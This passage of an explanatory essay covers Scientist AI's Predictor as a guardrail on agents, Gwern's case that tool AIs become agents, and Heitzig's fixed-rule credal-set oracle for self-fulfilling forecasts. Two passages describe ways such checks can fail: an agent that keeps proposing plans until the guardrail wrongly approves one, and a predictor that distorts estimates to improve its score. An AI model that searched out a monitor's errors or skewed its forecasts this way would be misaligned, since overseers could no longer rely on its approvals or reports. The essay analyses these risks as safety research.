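But a search through thousands of plans will also find the Predictor's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful plans, a program that keeps proposing plans until one is approved will eventually find one of those mistakes. The safety theorem doesn't cover this, because the paper leaves hostile questions and the safety of agents built around the Predictor to later work.

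Lu and Bengio would combine the Predictor with other safeguards. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent may install the patch, must get human approval or must fall back on a safer option. Independent checks and monitoring would catch some of the Predictor's errors.

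The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be satisfied with tools that only inform them. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach the destination. Waiting for human approval also slows decisions down. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. In chess matches between teams that each combined people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 teams increasingly lost games because of human mistakes.

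Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

Much of this supports the plan to build agents around a Predictor. An automatic guardrail needn't be as slow as a person. Several choices on Gwern's list, such as which data to study and how much computation to use, also need no feedback from deployment, because developers can judge them by how well the model fits a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to search databases and run simulations before answering, as long as any trained component that selects these steps aims to improve the fit to the posterior rather than to bring about some result in the world.

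The economic pressure is harder to resist when it applies to training itself. Gwern notes that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to a reinforcement-learning method. Live results are plentiful and directly relevant to what customers want, so a company that ignored them could fall behind one that used them. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the training pressure they want to exclude. Outsiders might not notice the change, since it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether its training was consequence-invariant.

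### Progress so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and LawZero's research page listed no test results for Scientist AI in late November 2026. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. In September, it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million to develop the system.

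Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic excerpt from a book about Canadian ideas, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system would first be used to monitor agents such as Claude and Gemini and block actions whose predicted risk is too high.

Researchers could test parts of the idea before building the full design, which doesn't start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing model with their data format and training objective could provide evidence about whether the method makes a model safer and more accurate.

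## An oracle that reports a range fixed by rule

When several forecasts would each come true if published, the Scientist AI design leaves the choice to a release program whose criteria people can audit. Heitzig would rather remove the choice. People want an oracle's answers to influence them, so the only worry is that a capable system could abuse its freedom to choose among them. Under Heitzig's proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

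A counterfactual oracle has nothing to choose either, but Heitzig rejects its questions because they are about a situation the user knows will not occur. The user asks how likely an event would be if they never learned the answer, but they are about to learn it.

Heitzig directs this objection partly at Fornasiere and colleagues, but it applies less well to their proposal. During training, they would ask what the probability would be if the oracle were to output q, for different values of q. Those questions describe worlds in which people see the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open which q to publish, but in a footnote they suggest picking the prediction that commits least about the future, which is close to Heitzig's idea.

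### The search for a correct public forecast

The proposal builds on an old debate about whether anyone can publish a correct forecast of a social event. There seemed to be an infinite regress, because people would react to each corrected forecast and make it wrong again.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. In their model, a commodity's price depends on suppliers' expectations, which depend on the published forecast. Simon studied elections, where a forecast can help the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists when reactions to it are continuous, and concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is getting the private prediction right.

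The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to be about a series of corrected forecasts that gradually catches up with the public's reaction. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they called this a tempting mistake. In an earlier example, the real chance fell twelve points for every ten added to the forecast, so each correction swung further from 0.5. But a forecaster who knew the reaction function could have announced 0.5 at the start and been right.

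Few forecasters know that much. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that they would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public prediction may exist without anyone ever finding it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that a statistically correct prediction may not exist at all, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

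Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows how to find such forecasts from observed reactions. The method works even when the reaction function jumps, provided the forecaster may randomise. In one example, the real chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5 and one percentage point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but choosing at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is right on average. The expected Brier penalty is then about 0.25, the worst available, whereas announcing 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

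### Why any single number is a choice

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money the startup gets and how hard everyone works. Without a forecast, the chance of success is 0.4. If the oracle forecasts 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance will match the forecast. But 0.8 is unstable, because with repeated asking, a forecast slightly below it would drift down to 0.1 and one slightly above it would drift up to 0.9.

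Whichever number the oracle reports, it influences the company's future on grounds that the question didn't supply. As in the bank-run example, accuracy doesn't determine which number to report, because 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well. Choosing 0.9 for the founder's sake would mean judging which future is better. Reporting the baseline of 0.4 doesn't avoid the problem, since that announcement would lower the chance to about 0.31.

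The oracle can avoid choosing a single probability by reporting a set of them, called a credal set. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle reports the set C. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should belong to C, so that the actual chance is one of the values reported. The oracle could then report the smallest set that meets this requirement.

There is no single smallest set. Both {0.1} and {0.9} meet the requirement, and neither can be reduced further, because the only smaller set is the empty set, which can't contain the reaction to itself. The oracle would again have to choose between 0.1 and 0.9. The requirement also allows the useless answer "between 0 and 1", and it doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who hears "0.1 to 0.9" may decide that she belongs at the top of the range and act on that.

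### The smallest set that survives every reading

Heitzig therefore asks for more. A set C is *strongly self-consistent* if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C′ stands for every possible part of C, including the empty set. In words, the answer contains exactly those probabilities that can result when a reader adopts some part of it and acts on that part. No way of reading the answer can make it wrong, and it includes no value that no reading would bring about.

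The empty part counts as no answer, so its result is the baseline, 0.4. Every strongly self-consistent set must therefore contain 0.4, which rules out both {0.1} and {0.9}.

To show that a smallest such set exists, let F(C) be the right-hand side of the definition. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, any operation with this property leaves some sets unchanged, and one of them lies inside all the others. For a short proof, we call C *sealed* when F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no reading of C leads outside it.

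1. The full range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so there is at least one sealed set. Let L be the part that all sealed sets share.
2. L lies inside every sealed set C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(L) lies inside every sealed set, it lies inside L, which makes L sealed too.
3. Applying F again gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is also sealed and must contain L. Each contains the other, so F(L) = L.

Every strongly self-consistent set is sealed and therefore contains L, the answer the oracle reports. If nobody's behaviour depends on the answer, L is the ordinary single forecast. The rule is also symmetric between success and failure, so asking for the chance of failure would give the mirror image of the same set.

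The theorem doesn't require continuity, so the rule works even where no single forecast is correct. With the hospital alarm, for example, a forecast of 60 per cent led to 20 and a forecast of 20 led back to 60. If doctors don't treat when there is no forecast, the baseline is 60 per cent and the smallest answer is "20 or 60 per cent". That answer is correct however doctors interpret it, since they will either treat or not. But a conditional prediction would be more useful because it would show which figure goes with treatment.

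### From the baseline to the equilibrium

Checking every subset soon becomes impractical, because a set of 16 values has 65,536 subsets. The calculation is much simpler if the oracle may report only an unbroken interval and two conditions hold. First, the reaction to single forecasts must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises. Second, the reaction to a range must never lie outside the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig proves that the answer then runs from the baseline to the equilibrium that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and asking repeatedly.

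At the ticket site, let f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7), and suppose the chance of a sell-out is 0.5 if the site publishes nothing. Repeated asking gives 0.64, then 0.682, and approaches 0.70, as retraining did, so the oracle reports "between 0.5 and 0.7". If buyers settle on any number in that range, the chance of a sell-out is between 0.64 and 0.70, which is still inside the range. If the site rounds the upper end up to the next hundredth at each step, the search goes from 0.50 to 0.64, 0.69 and then 0.70, reaching the limit in three steps.

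The interval meets only half of the strict definition because it includes some values, such as 0.57, that no reading would bring about. If buyers reacted to the highest number they saw, the strict answer would be a list few people would want to read, containing 0.50, 0.64, 0.682, the rest of that sequence, and its limit, 0.70.

The ticket site also shows a drawback of the rule. The site has only one self-consistent forecast, 0.70, so an oracle required to be self-consistent would have had no choice of forecasts to abuse. But because the rule includes the baseline in every answer, the site still publishes a range twenty points wide.

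### Who chooses now

In the startup example, Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the middle of a range, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the chance of success towards 0.4. This breaks the condition about ranges. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest strongly self-consistent set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because asking repeatedly, starting from the baseline, leads down to 0.1.

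Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. Here the set runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which treats all three forecasts alike but gives the founder very little information.

| Report | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Minimal answer, spanning 0.10 to 0.40 | about 0.22 |
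| Even-handed answer, 0.10 to 0.90 | about 0.41 |

These figures follow from Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction. The oracle has no discretion under either variant, but the designer can nearly double or halve the startup's chances by choosing between them. This is still better than letting the oracle choose again for each question, because the designer chooses once and in public.

The baseline matters just as much. If the two conditions for the simple case held and the startup's chance without a forecast were 0.79, the oracle would report a range from 0.10 to 0.79. With a baseline of 0.81, it would report 0.81 to 0.90. A small error in estimating the baseline could therefore turn a discouraging report into an encouraging one, or the reverse. Heitzig defends leaving out the equilibria on the far side of the threshold because someone who starts at the baseline would never reach them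 by asking. But a founder with a baseline of 0.79 would surely want to know that slightly more confidence could lead to 0.90.

A neutral rule can also lead to a forecast that helps cause a disaster. If nervous depositors gave the newspaper's bank a 0.65 chance of a run before any forecast, the range would be 0.65 to 0.9, and publishing it would make a run more likely. Bengio and colleagues' release program could publish the less harmful 0.1 instead. Heitzig's rule is designed not to favor less harmful forecasts, so a guardrail would have to prevent the harm, which it could do by withholding the range.

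### Training the predictor inside

Heitzig splits the oracle into two parts, much as Scientist AI separates its Predictor from its release program. A neural network estimates how likely the event would be after each report the oracle might make. A search program uses those estimates to find the set that the rule prescribes, and the oracle publishes that set.

At the ticket site, the network might estimate a 0.67 chance of a sell-out if the site publishes "between 0.5 and 0.7". Once sales close, developers score that 0.67 against the outcome with the logarithmic rule. Proper scoring rules for sets of probabilities are hard to design, but this method doesn't need one because it scores a single probability.

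The update must treat the published range as given, with no gradient passing back through the search that selected it. Otherwise the network could improve its score by distorting its estimates for other reports so that the search selects a range with a more predictable outcome. A predictor of conditional outcomes has the same incentive to misreport an option's outcome to keep a client from taking that option. Keeping the network with the best live score would also reward this distortion.

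The network must also estimate reactions that nobody has observed, a problem Heitzig leaves open. A site that always publishes "between 0.5 and 0.7" learns how buyers react to that range, but the search also needs their reactions to single forecasts of 0.5, 0.64 and 0.682. Mistakes about these may go unnoticed. If the network wrongly put the equilibrium at 0.9, the site would publish "between 0.5 and 0.9". If buyers then acted on the midpoint, the real chance would be 0.70, well inside the range, and nobody could tell from sales that the upper end was wrong. To find out, the site would have to publish some forecasts that the rule didn't select.
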